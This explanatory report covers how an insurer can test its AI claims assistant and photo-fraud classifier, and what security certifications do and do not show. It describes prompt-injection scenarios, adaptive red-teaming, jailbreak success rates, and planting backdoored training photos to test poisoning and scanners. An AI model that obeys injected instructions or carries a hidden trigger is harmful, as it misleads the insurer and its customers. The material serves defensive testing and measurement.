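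Testers also need a reliable way to recognise a successful attack. Many studies use a language model as the judge. If the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures, a true success rate α appears in the results as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If the true success rate is 1%, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and counts 2% of failures as successes produces a measured rate of about 2.9%, and most of the successes it counts are actually failures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge with 80% accuracy on two equally vulnerable systems can produce success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. The insurer can avoid most of this error by having ordinary code check whether the inspection field changed.

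### Testing with each control on and off

The insurer should test the assistant with every control running and again with each one switched off, because the first test alone cannot show which controls work. When Anthropic did this for its browser agent, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each figure came from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference between 8.0% and 7.6%. There is no good evidence that the old safeguards protected this model, although they did seem to help some others.

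Controls can also overlap. If two filters catch the same injections, switching off either one changes nothing, and the insurer might conclude that both are useless. Testing with both switched off would correct that mistake. The attackers should also search for new attacks against each combination of controls. Otherwise, a new filter gets credit for blocking attacks that nobody had adapted to evade it.

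Testers can check limits on tools more directly by replacing the language model with a short script that makes the worst possible tool calls, such as looking up a stranger's policy or marking a car as inspected. The limits should block every call. This test shows what would happen if an injection succeeded, without testers having to find one that works, and the result stays valid when the supplier changes the model.

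The insurer also needs to measure how much each control interferes with ordinary work. It can run the same normal emails, including some with legitimate instructions, with the control on and off, and compare how many the assistant handles correctly. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that training Gemini to ignore injected instructions did not significantly affect its performance on normal tasks. A buyer should ask how many tasks were tested to support such a claim, since a small test can miss a serious loss. As in the daily regression tests, reliably detecting a three-point fall takes about 1,800 emails per run.

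### Fixed attack lists and adaptive tests

A fixed list of attacks contains ones that worked on earlier systems. Developers may have trained their model on these attacks or written filters for them, so a low success rate may show only that the list is old.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the strongest attack from an existing benchmark succeeded in 11% of scenarios against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random subset of the tasks and tried them on the rest, where the best one succeeded in 81% of scenarios. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces that the testers hadn't used to develop them.

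Nasr and colleagues found a larger gap for two defences that rely on prompting. One marks off text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after any outside text. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded against both defences more than 95% of the time.

In an adaptive test, a person or program with full knowledge of the defence keeps revising the attacks that came closest to succeeding. Testing the resulting attack on scenarios that weren't used to develop it, as CAISI did, shows whether it would also work elsewhere.

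Tests should also let attackers apply what they learn in one scenario to the next. Kurakin and colleagues' strongest swarm of attacking agents beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios within 150 tries when it started without any recorded strategies. When the agents could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, the figure rose to 95%.

Fixed lists are still useful for daily regression tests. A failure is also informative, since a system that is vulnerable to old public attacks will probably be vulnerable to new ones.

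If an adaptive test finds nothing, the testers may not have been skilled enough. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference system known to have the weakness. The insurer could turn off the assistant's tool limits, run it on an open model that Kurakin and colleagues broke in 99% of scenarios, and ask its testers to attack it. If they fail there as well, their failure to break the real assistant is only weak evidence that its controls work.

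Kaur also explains how to interpret a test that finds nothing. Suppose a testing team would break into a weak system in 90% of tests and a sound one in 10%. The team would then find nothing in 10% of tests on the weak system and 90% on the sound one, so that result is nine times as likely if the system is sound. If the team would break into even a sound system 85% of the time, finding nothing is only 1.5 times as likely if the system is sound (15% against 10%). A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a test can distinguish good systems from bad ones.

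### How much a clean run rules out

If an attack fails in all n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its success probability p is about 3/n. This comes from setting the chance of no successes, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for p, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials with no successes, the true rate could still be 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

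The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. With that many scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (the 95% upper confidence bound), and this bound applies only to similar scenarios and equally skilled attackers.

A pass mark of zero can also fail a good system by chance. Allowing one or two successes reduces that risk but requires more trials. Each row of the table gives the same 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

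| Successful attacks allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.1% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% |

Comparing two systems takes far more trials than testing one against a pass mark. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 trials of each version, and the test would still miss the improvement one time in five. An insurer with a budget for 300 trials can check whether a filter meets a pass mark of 1%, but not whether a new version halves the attack success rate.

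These figures assume independent trials. If the insurer writes 12 injections and makes 25 variants of each, an assistant that resists one variant will probably resist the others. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

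In an adaptive attack, the tries within a scenario depend on each other even more. If a tester sends 100 emails, each based on the response to the last, they count as one trial, so a trial in the insurer's claim is a scenario with all its 100 tries. If the attacker also carries lessons from one scenario to the next, the scenarios become dependent too. This gives a more realistic worst case, but the 3/n rule no longer strictly applies.

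### From one attempt to many

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 39%, by the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. To be 95% confident that this chance is no more than 5%, the insurer would need about 5,800 single-attempt trials with no successes.

The formula also shows why a control can seem more effective when judged on single attempts than it is against repeated ones. Anthropic's improved browser safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% per attempt, a fall of more than 80%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would fall only from nearly 100% to 76%.

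Real attempts are rarely independent. The table compares three measurements with what the formula predicts from the rate for a single attempt.

| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five malicious tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |

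The second row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the third from VentureBeat. The formula overestimates the success rate in each case, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is 5% per attempt, so the formula predicts a 99% success rate after 100 attempts, but the attacker can't succeed in more than half the scenarios.

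The formula can instead underestimate success when an attacker learns from refusals, so the insurer should measure success after the full number of tries rather than calculate it from the first try.

Success rates per attempt and per scenario cannot be compared, even when they come from the same event. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports a competition in which one chat in 25 led to a violation but the attack success rate was 100%. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which participants could try an attack before submitting it for judging. Successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submitted attacks.

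Mixing these rates can make a weak attack look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a jailbreaking paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, they sent each harmful request unchanged 50 times to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, which gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. A supplier's success rate is therefore of little use unless the supplier also states the number of tries and what it counted.

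An average can also hide the most serious attacks. CAISI's 57% covered tasks ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script was among the more successful attacks and would have given the attacker control of the computer. The insurer should report a separate rate for each kind of harm and spend most of its testing budget on the worst. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* likewise describes risk-based testing as particularly suitable for machine learning.

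### Attacking the classifier and the assistant

To test the photo classifier, testers start with pictures of faked damage that it correctly flags and alter each one until it passes or they run out of queries. They should do this once with access to the weights, to find the worst case, and once through the API with a garage's quota and the same compression as real uploads. A person should check that each altered photo still looks convincing, since a picture of noise would not get a claim paid even if it passed the classifier.

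Some tests don't require simulating an attack. ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) includes metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and checks that it doesn't. The insurer could crop honest photos slightly and count how many verdicts change, without knowing which claims are fraudulent. ETSI also lists differential testing, which compares systems on the same inputs. If the insurer sends 10,000 recent photos to the old and new classifiers, staff need to examine only the photos that the two classify differently.

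Each scenario for the assistant needs a normal task, a place where an outsider could put text, and a harmful tool call. Testers plant an injection there, ask the assistant to do the task, and check the result with code. The scenarios should include long email threads, attachments and garage invoices, because an injection that fails in a short email may work in a long one. Testers should also try to get data out, for instance by trying to make the assistant display an image from a server they control and checking whether that server receives a request.

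### Planting backdoors

Poisoning tests check whether false examples can reach the training data and what effect they have there. To check the first, testers file false appeals through the normal process, without telling the staff who handle them, and count how many photos reach the training set. They must keep a private list of these photos so they can remove them before the real retraining.

For the second, the insurer trains a separate copy of the classifier with as many poisoned photos as got through. Each is a fake that carries the same harmless mark and is labelled "honest". Testers then submit other fakes, some with the mark and some without. If the marked fakes pass more often, the backdoor works. Results vary between training runs, so the insurer should train at least three copies. It should store them away from the live system and delete them afterwards.

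Planted backdoors can also test a scanner. Suppose the insurer runs the scanner on ten poisoned classifiers and ten clean ones, and it flags nine of the poisoned ones. The 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would still extend down to 56%. The clean classifiers are needed to check for false alarms, because a scanner that flags everything would find all ten backdoors. Good results apply only to triggers like the ones the testers planted.

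### Replaying the past to test drift monitoring

To test a drift monitor, the insurer can train a classifier on one year of old claims, then replay the following year's claims in date order. The monitor must receive each fraud label on the date the insurer originally learned it. If it gets all the labels at once, it will seem to detect changes months sooner than it really could.

Testers first replay the year without changes and count the alarms. They have to investigate each one, because some may reflect real drift in the old data. Then they pick a random date and add a known change from that point on, such as enough confirmed frauds to raise the share of fraud from 1% to 3%. The delay is the time from that date to the first alarm. Repeating this with different dates and kinds of change, including gradual ones, shows how the delay varies.

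Staff are part of the monitor, so they need testing too. The 85% chance of an alarm in the first month, calculated earlier for 200 reviews and an alarm at four frauds, is correct only if reviewers recognise every fraud. If they recognise 80%, the chance falls to 71%. The insurer can measure the share they recognise by slipping known fakes into their normal work.

### Testing the API

The testers get the same kind of account as a garage and try to exceed what it allows. They request other garages' claims directly by changing the claim number, then ask the assistant for the same information. Because ordinary code decides who may see a claim, the insurer can test every type of request from every type of account instead of taking a sample.

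To test the quota, testers set up five garages that share a bank account and see how many photos the garages can submit between them. They should also send many requests at once, because if the software counts a request only after answering it, 200 simultaneous requests could all pass a limit of ten. To test the cost limits, they ask questions that make the assistant perform as many look-ups and write as much as possible, and check that spending stops at the cap. A separate spending limit at the supplier protects the insurer if its own cap fails.

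The penetration test should also include the outside scans for exposed model servers and open storage, and a search of the insurer's public apps and code for keys.

### Planting records to test for leakage

Before fine-tuning the assistant, the insurer can add emails from invented claimants, often called canaries, each with a random six-digit policy number. Some canaries should appear once and others several times, as they would in an email chain. They must skip redaction, because the test is for learning what the model does with details that redaction misses.

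If the insurer can obtain the fine-tuned model's probabilities, testers give the model the rest of each planted email and rank all million possible policy numbers by the probability it assigns them. If the model has memorised nothing, the real number has a 0.1% chance of being in the top 1,000. With 100 planted records, two or more would rank that high by chance less than 0.5% of the time. If the supplier provides only text, testers have to ask for the numbers repeatedly, which is a much weaker test. Either way, the insurer needs to fine-tune the model again without the invented emails before the assistant goes live.

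To test retrieval, the insurer puts a document containing a different made-up word in each garage's files, then searches for each word from every other garage's account. With 300 garages, this takes 89,700 searches, which a program can run without calling the language model. Testers should examine the passages the search returns, not just the assistant's answer, because the model may receive another garage's document without mentioning it. Searching the logs for the same words also shows where copies end up.

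### Tools and benchmarks

Most public tools for testing agents use fixed attacks that no longer challenge the best models. Kurakin and colleagues consider three benchmarks saturated since autumn 2025: AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test agents with tools, and WASP, which tests web-browsing agents. The insurer can still use the benchmarks' scenarios with new attacks. CAISI has published AgentDojo-Inspect, an extended version of AgentDojo that fixes bugs and adds tasks such as running malicious code and stealing whole databases.

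The newest models also resist nearly all the recorded attacks from the Gray Swan competition. Dziemian and colleagues have published the competition's test environment, along with 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. A closed model's resistance to those 95 is therefore weak evidence that it is secure. They offer testing on the full set of 2,679 attacks on request. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that work on robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. The insurer should therefore prefer attacks that beat the most robust models.

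Good adaptive tools are harder to obtain, because developers keep their strongest attackers private to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open adaptive attacker that others could reproduce, Prompt Siren. It succeeded in 2 of the 80 scenarios they ran with Google's outside defences on, while their own swarm succeeded in 6. An insurer without specialists would get more from hiring skilled testers than from running Prompt Siren and reporting that few attacks succeeded.

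For image classifiers, the attacks used by the RobustBench leaderboard are a good starting point, and even its top-ranked models have much room to improve. Testers still have to adapt the attacks to the insurer's compression and any other defences. ADWIN and the population stability index are ready-made monitors for a drift replay, and LiRA tests for membership inference if the insurer has the resources to train the reference models. Benchmarks cannot test whether each user can see only the claims they are allowed to see, because that depends on the insurer's own accounts and records.

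### The insurer's test plan

The insurer can combine these procedures into a plan with the following samples and pass marks.

| Risk | Test and sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 300 photos of faked damage, with up to 1,000 queries each | At most 48 get past the classifier |
| Prompt injection | 300 scenarios, with 100 adapted tries each | No record changes or data sent out without approval |
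| Careless approval | 100 bad changes to dummy claims, mixed into three months of handlers' work | Handlers approve at most 10 |
| Harm to legitimate use | 1,800 ordinary emails, with controls on and off | At most three percentage points fewer handled correctly |
| Poisoning | 100 false appeals, then test classifiers trained with the photos that got through | At most 15 reach the training data, and the mark helps at most 5% of 300 other fakes to pass |
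| Drift | 100 replays in which fraud rises from 1% to 3% | An alarm within two months in at least 90, and at most two false alarms a year |
| API | Every type of request from every type of account; five linked garages | No access to others' claims, one shared quota, spending within the cap |
| Memorised data | 100 invented claimants in the fine-tuning emails | At most one policy number in the top 1,000 |
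| Retrieved data | One marked document per garage, with searches from all the others | No document found |

The insurer can set the pass mark for evasion from the loss it can bear. If it expects 500 altered photos a year on claims of £900 and will accept losses of £90,000, it can let 20% through. A test in which 60 of 300 altered photos get through gives a rate of exactly 20%, but the true rate could be about 24%. If at most 48 get through, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 20%. A classifier without adversarial training would probably fail, but the insurer could then lower the limit for automatic payments instead of replacing the classifier.

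A pass mark of zero is realistic for injection only because the test counts changes that get past the tool limits. The model itself will probably obey some injections. The insurer should record how often this happens, so it can compare suppliers and notice when an update makes the model worse. At the price and prompt length used earlier for Claude Fable 5, 30,000 tries would cost about $1,500 for input, plus the cost of the model's output and the testers' time.

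The approval test measures how far the insurer can rely on its handlers. If they approve 10 of the 100 bad changes, their true approval rate for such changes could be about 16%. The drift threshold of four frauds in 200 reviews also allows for some human error. It should raise an alarm within two months in about 98% of replays if reviewers recognise every fraud, and in 91% if they recognise four out of five.

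These results go out of date when the system or its attackers change. ETSI (2026) says that one-off audits are no longer sufficient for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. Its baseline standard requires organisations to address the security risks of any new or changed setting. The insurer can make this requirement specific by deciding in advance which events trigger which tests.

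| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or its fallback | Injection, legitimate use |
| The assistant gets a new tool, permission or data source | Injection, API, retrieved data |
| Staff change the system prompt, a filter or a model setting | Injection, legitimate use |
| The insurer retrains the photo classifier | Evasion, poisoning, drift |
| The insurer fine-tunes the assistant | Injection, legitimate use, memorised data |
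| A drift alarm proves correct, or an attack succeeds | The tests for the control that failed |
| A much better attacking model or method appears | Evasion, injection |
| Six months pass without a full test | All of them |

The insurer also needs to practise recovering from a failure. ETSI requires developers and operators to test their plans for handling incidents and restoring AI systems. The insurer could announce a simulated injection to the staff on duty twice a year, without advance notice, and time how long they take to switch off the affected tool, find every record it changed and restore the correct values.

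## What meeting a baseline does and does not show

An insurer that passes its own tests may want to tell customers and regulators that it meets a recognised baseline. They could take this to mean that the required controls exist, that the controls work in tests, or that organisations with these controls suffer less harm. Each claim needs different evidence, as the quota on the garages' API illustrates.

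| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | Documents, settings and code | The software has a quota for each business |
| It works in tests | Attempts to defeat it | Five linked garages cannot get more than one quota between them |
| It reduces harm | Incident records from similar organisations with and without it | Insurers with such quotas lose less to altered photos |

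A quota can fail the test if, for instance, the software gives each API key its own allowance. Even a quota that passes may save no money, because a fraudster who prepares photos on a substitute model needs to submit each one only once.

### Checking that the controls exist

Conformity assessment checks whether a system or organisation meets stated requirements. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the two levels of assessment in Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme. At the basic level, an organisation completes an online self-assessment, its board signs it off, and a certification body reviews it. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing of a sample of the organisation's systems.

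ETSI's counterpart for its AI baseline is the specification TS 104 216. In the baseline standard, ETSI describes it as guidance on evaluating AI systems, but organisations don't have to use it to conform. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the specification was still in development. ETSI's May article, *A world first* (2026), mentions the baseline standard's implementation guide but not TS 104 216.

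ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), an earlier specification for internet-connected consumer devices, suggests what a similar document for AI might contain. Its 135 pages give test cases and assessment criteria for every provision, including the recommended ones. With such a document for AI, all assessors would at least ask the same questions. But unless it supplied the thresholds that the AI standard lacks, they would still have to set their own limits, such as how many retouched photos are too many.

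Assessors can also interpret the same evidence differently. To reduce this, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) scores each control from 0 to 3 on evidence in a project's files, then uses fixed rules to work out how feasible known attack techniques are. In one test on KServe, an open-source AI project, raising a chosen set of scores to the maximum increased the number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band from 2 to 9, but the worst-case risk stayed the same because other controls were still missing. The test changed only the scores, not the software, and the framework does not predict how often attacks will happen.

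A supplier may instead offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its requirements cover matters such as leadership, planning and performance evaluation. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which concerns AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, points out that conforming to the standard does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure. A certified supplier could therefore sell a model that follows most injected instructions.

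A separate European standard on AI cybersecurity is still a draft. It comes from the joint European committee responsible for the standards that will support the AI Act. The comment period for the German edition of the draft, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), closed on 15 July.

### Why a certificate ages quickly

If an assessor tests the insurer's assistant on 1 March and the supplier replaces the language model on 20 March, the permission checks still work because they are ordinary code. But the injection test results no longer apply, because they describe a model the insurer no longer uses. A customer who sees the certificate in April can't tell which findings still hold.

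Such changes are common. In the 2026 audit by Chauvin and colleagues, 8 of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days. At that rate, if every endpoint were equally likely to change, only about 7% would stay the same for a year, which is how long a Cyber Essentials certificate lasts. The real share is probably higher, since some endpoints change often and others hardly ever. Retraining and drift also outdate the photo classifier's old results.

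In January 2026, ETSI launched TS 104 008, a method for assessing AI systems continuously. An organisation turns each requirement into a metric and a machine-readable specification, collects evidence automatically, and looks for breaches as they happen. For example, the insurer could specify an alarm whenever four frauds are found in its monthly review of 200 passed claims. An auditor could then check whether the reviews took place and what staff did after each alarm.

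Continuous assessment covers only what someone has chosen to measure. If the insurer had monitored the population stability index, fraud using real hail damage might not have changed it, and the insurer would have appeared compliant throughout. Adaptive attacks are also hard to automate fully, so the insurer would still need its scheduled tests.

### Do certified organisations suffer less harm?

Cyber Essentials began in 2014, so researchers have had time to study it. Such and colleagues checked its controls against a random sample of 200 known vulnerabilities, 137 of which affected at least one of the small companies they considered. The controls fully mitigated 69% of the 137 and partly mitigated another 29%.

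Woods and Seymour (2024) explain in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* why the combined figure of 98.5% (before rounding) overstates the protection. The study assumed that companies install patches promptly, and it chose vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that suit them. Only about 5% of vulnerabilities are ever exploited. The controls failed to mitigate two of the 137 vulnerabilities, and if half of all real attacks used those two, the controls would stop at most half.

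The government's 2024 evaluation surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. It relied on their opinions rather than a measure of successful attacks, because organisations may rarely experience such attacks or may not want to disclose them. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the organisations without certificates reported similarly high confidence in their own security, so confidence is poor evidence of protection. The evaluators also did not match the two groups in detail, and DSIT acknowledges that certificate holders may have been more inclined towards security to begin with.

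Insurance records are better evidence because they count actual claims. The evaluation cites 2022 data showing 80% fewer claims from organisations with Cyber Essentials than from others with the same insurance policy. The cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, put the difference at 92% in her October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* and concluded that the scheme was working.

However, careful firms may be more likely to certify. Suppose certification had no effect, and that each year careful firms made one claim per 100 firms while careless firms made ten. If 90% of certified firms and 10% of uncertified firms were careful, certified firms would make 1.9 claims per 100 firms and uncertified firms would make 9.1. The certified firms' rate would be 79% lower, which is close to the figure from 2022.

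Real firms probably don't divide so sharply, and some certify for other reasons. The most common main reason, given by 35% of certificate holders, was that government contracts required certification. But certified firms are unusual. The Record reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible.

A compulsory scheme reduces self-selection, because careful firms are not the only ones that certify. The wealth manager St James's Place required its partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and reported about 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. There was no comparison group, so some of the fall could have come from other security work or a change in the number of attacks. IASME also runs the scheme, so it has an interest in the result.

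Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 field studies of security controls. Reducing the number of ways into a network was the most consistently effective measure, followed by patching software promptly. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, reduced the risk of compromise by 99% in a study of Microsoft accounts. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multifactor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in claims.

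One explanation is that organisations implement it inconsistently. Another is that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one, so rules that merely require specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. This is a serious objection to certifying AI systems from a checklist, because an insurer could tick the box for human approval even if its handlers approved every change without reading it.

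The same review found evidence of the self-selection problem. Organisations with multifactor authentication paid ransoms in 69% of cases, compared with 81% for those without it. Multifactor authentication does not help restore encrypted files, so the difference probably reflects better overall security at the organisations that use it.

Bias can also make good controls look harmful. Woods and Böhme show in *SoK* that simple correlations between security and harm can be spurious. A large insurer might attract more fraudsters than a small one and therefore buy more protection. A study that ignored size could then find more fraud at insurers with more controls.

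### No outcome study for AI baselines

No comparable study appears to exist for an AI baseline. ETSI expects its standard to strengthen protection and lower compliance costs, but its May article gives no data on incidents. The text became a European standard only in December 2025, so few organisations could have followed it long enough for researchers to study its effects.

A regulator could avoid self-selection by choosing at random which firms adopt the baseline first. If 10% of firms had a serious incident each year and the baseline halved that rate, the study would need about 430 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

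The study would also have to count incidents the same way at every firm. ETSI requires operators to log what their systems do, so a firm that follows the standard may discover injections that another firm would miss. Its incident record could look worse even if it suffered less harm. Independent investigators could reduce this bias by examining a random sample of claims at every firm.

### Ordinary failings or new ones?

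Without outcome data, specialists disagree about which protections should come first. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argue that research on adversarial inputs concentrates on methods that real attackers seldom need. They describe phishing pages that caused trouble for a commercial detector with simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

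Several cases from 2026 support this view. The fake Privacy Filter needed only a user willing to run a script, 302.ai left its storage unprotected, and attackers linked to ShinyHunters used stolen API keys. EchoLeak used more specialised methods, but only in a demonstration by researchers.

These cases are not a representative sample. Known incidents probably underrepresent prompt injection, because a successful injection may leave only a normal-looking tool call in a private log, while anyone scanning the internet can find an open storage bucket. OWASP, which considered expert judgement as well as incidents, ranked prompt injection first.

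By contrast, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that legacy security practices alone cannot fully address the new threats to advanced AI systems. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells AI security testing and audits, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand its market. Their argument still holds for the insurer's assistant, because a claimant's email can cause a false inspection record even when every login is valid and all the software is patched.

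Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Ordinary security failings can cause most incidents even if ordinary controls miss an important minority. The insurer should deal with exposed servers and stolen keys first because they are common and relatively cheap to prevent, but it should limit what a prompt injection could do with any new tool before giving that tool to the assistant.

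### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company says they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its own AI tools (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). They compromised engineers' computers for months and used the AI tool to reach the wallet systems, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). Unauthorised withdrawals then continued for nearly four hours, averaging at least $26 million a minute.

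Most of this supports the case for ordinary security. Fake interviews and tampered software work without AI, and stopping the attackers on the engineers' computers would have kept them from the AI tool. A strict automatic limit on withdrawals could have reduced the loss however the attackers got in. But the expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* says that Binance's own AI tools became part of the hack, and that it exposed failures in workplace AI security as well as the danger of fake interviews.

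How strongly the theft supports the other side depends on how the attackers controlled that tool. If they used an engineer's login, the tool was another program with too much access, a familiar problem. If they planted text that the tool treated as instructions, checking the engineer's login would not have helped. In either case, narrower permissions would have made the tool less useful to the attackers. ETSI's AI baseline requires such limits, but so does any sound rule about giving software only the access it needs.

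Binance rebuilt systems and revoked credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). These ordinary remedies remove the attackers' existing access but would not, on their own, limit what the next person to hijack the AI tool could do with it.

### What experts rank highest

Expert rankings offer limited help with an insurer's priorities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously, see one another's reasons and can revise their ratings. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They expected the most severe harm over the next five years from:

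- dangerous AI capabilities
- competition between AI developers or states
- AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- false information.

These are mainly risks to society. The weapons and cyberattacks category covers people who use AI to attack others, not people who attack an insurer's AI assistant.

Gekker and colleagues' agenda relates more closely to security baselines. They drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked priorities separately by importance and cost-effectiveness.

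| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | A shared collection of AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for the most demanding security testing |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents | Plans for responding to incidents |

An insurer can limit its assistant's permissions and prepare a response plan now, though deterring foreign governments is not its job. Information sharing also ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness. If insurers pooled their records of injections, false appeals and missed fraud, along with the number of claims each had handled, researchers could start comparing firms that meet a baseline with firms that don't.
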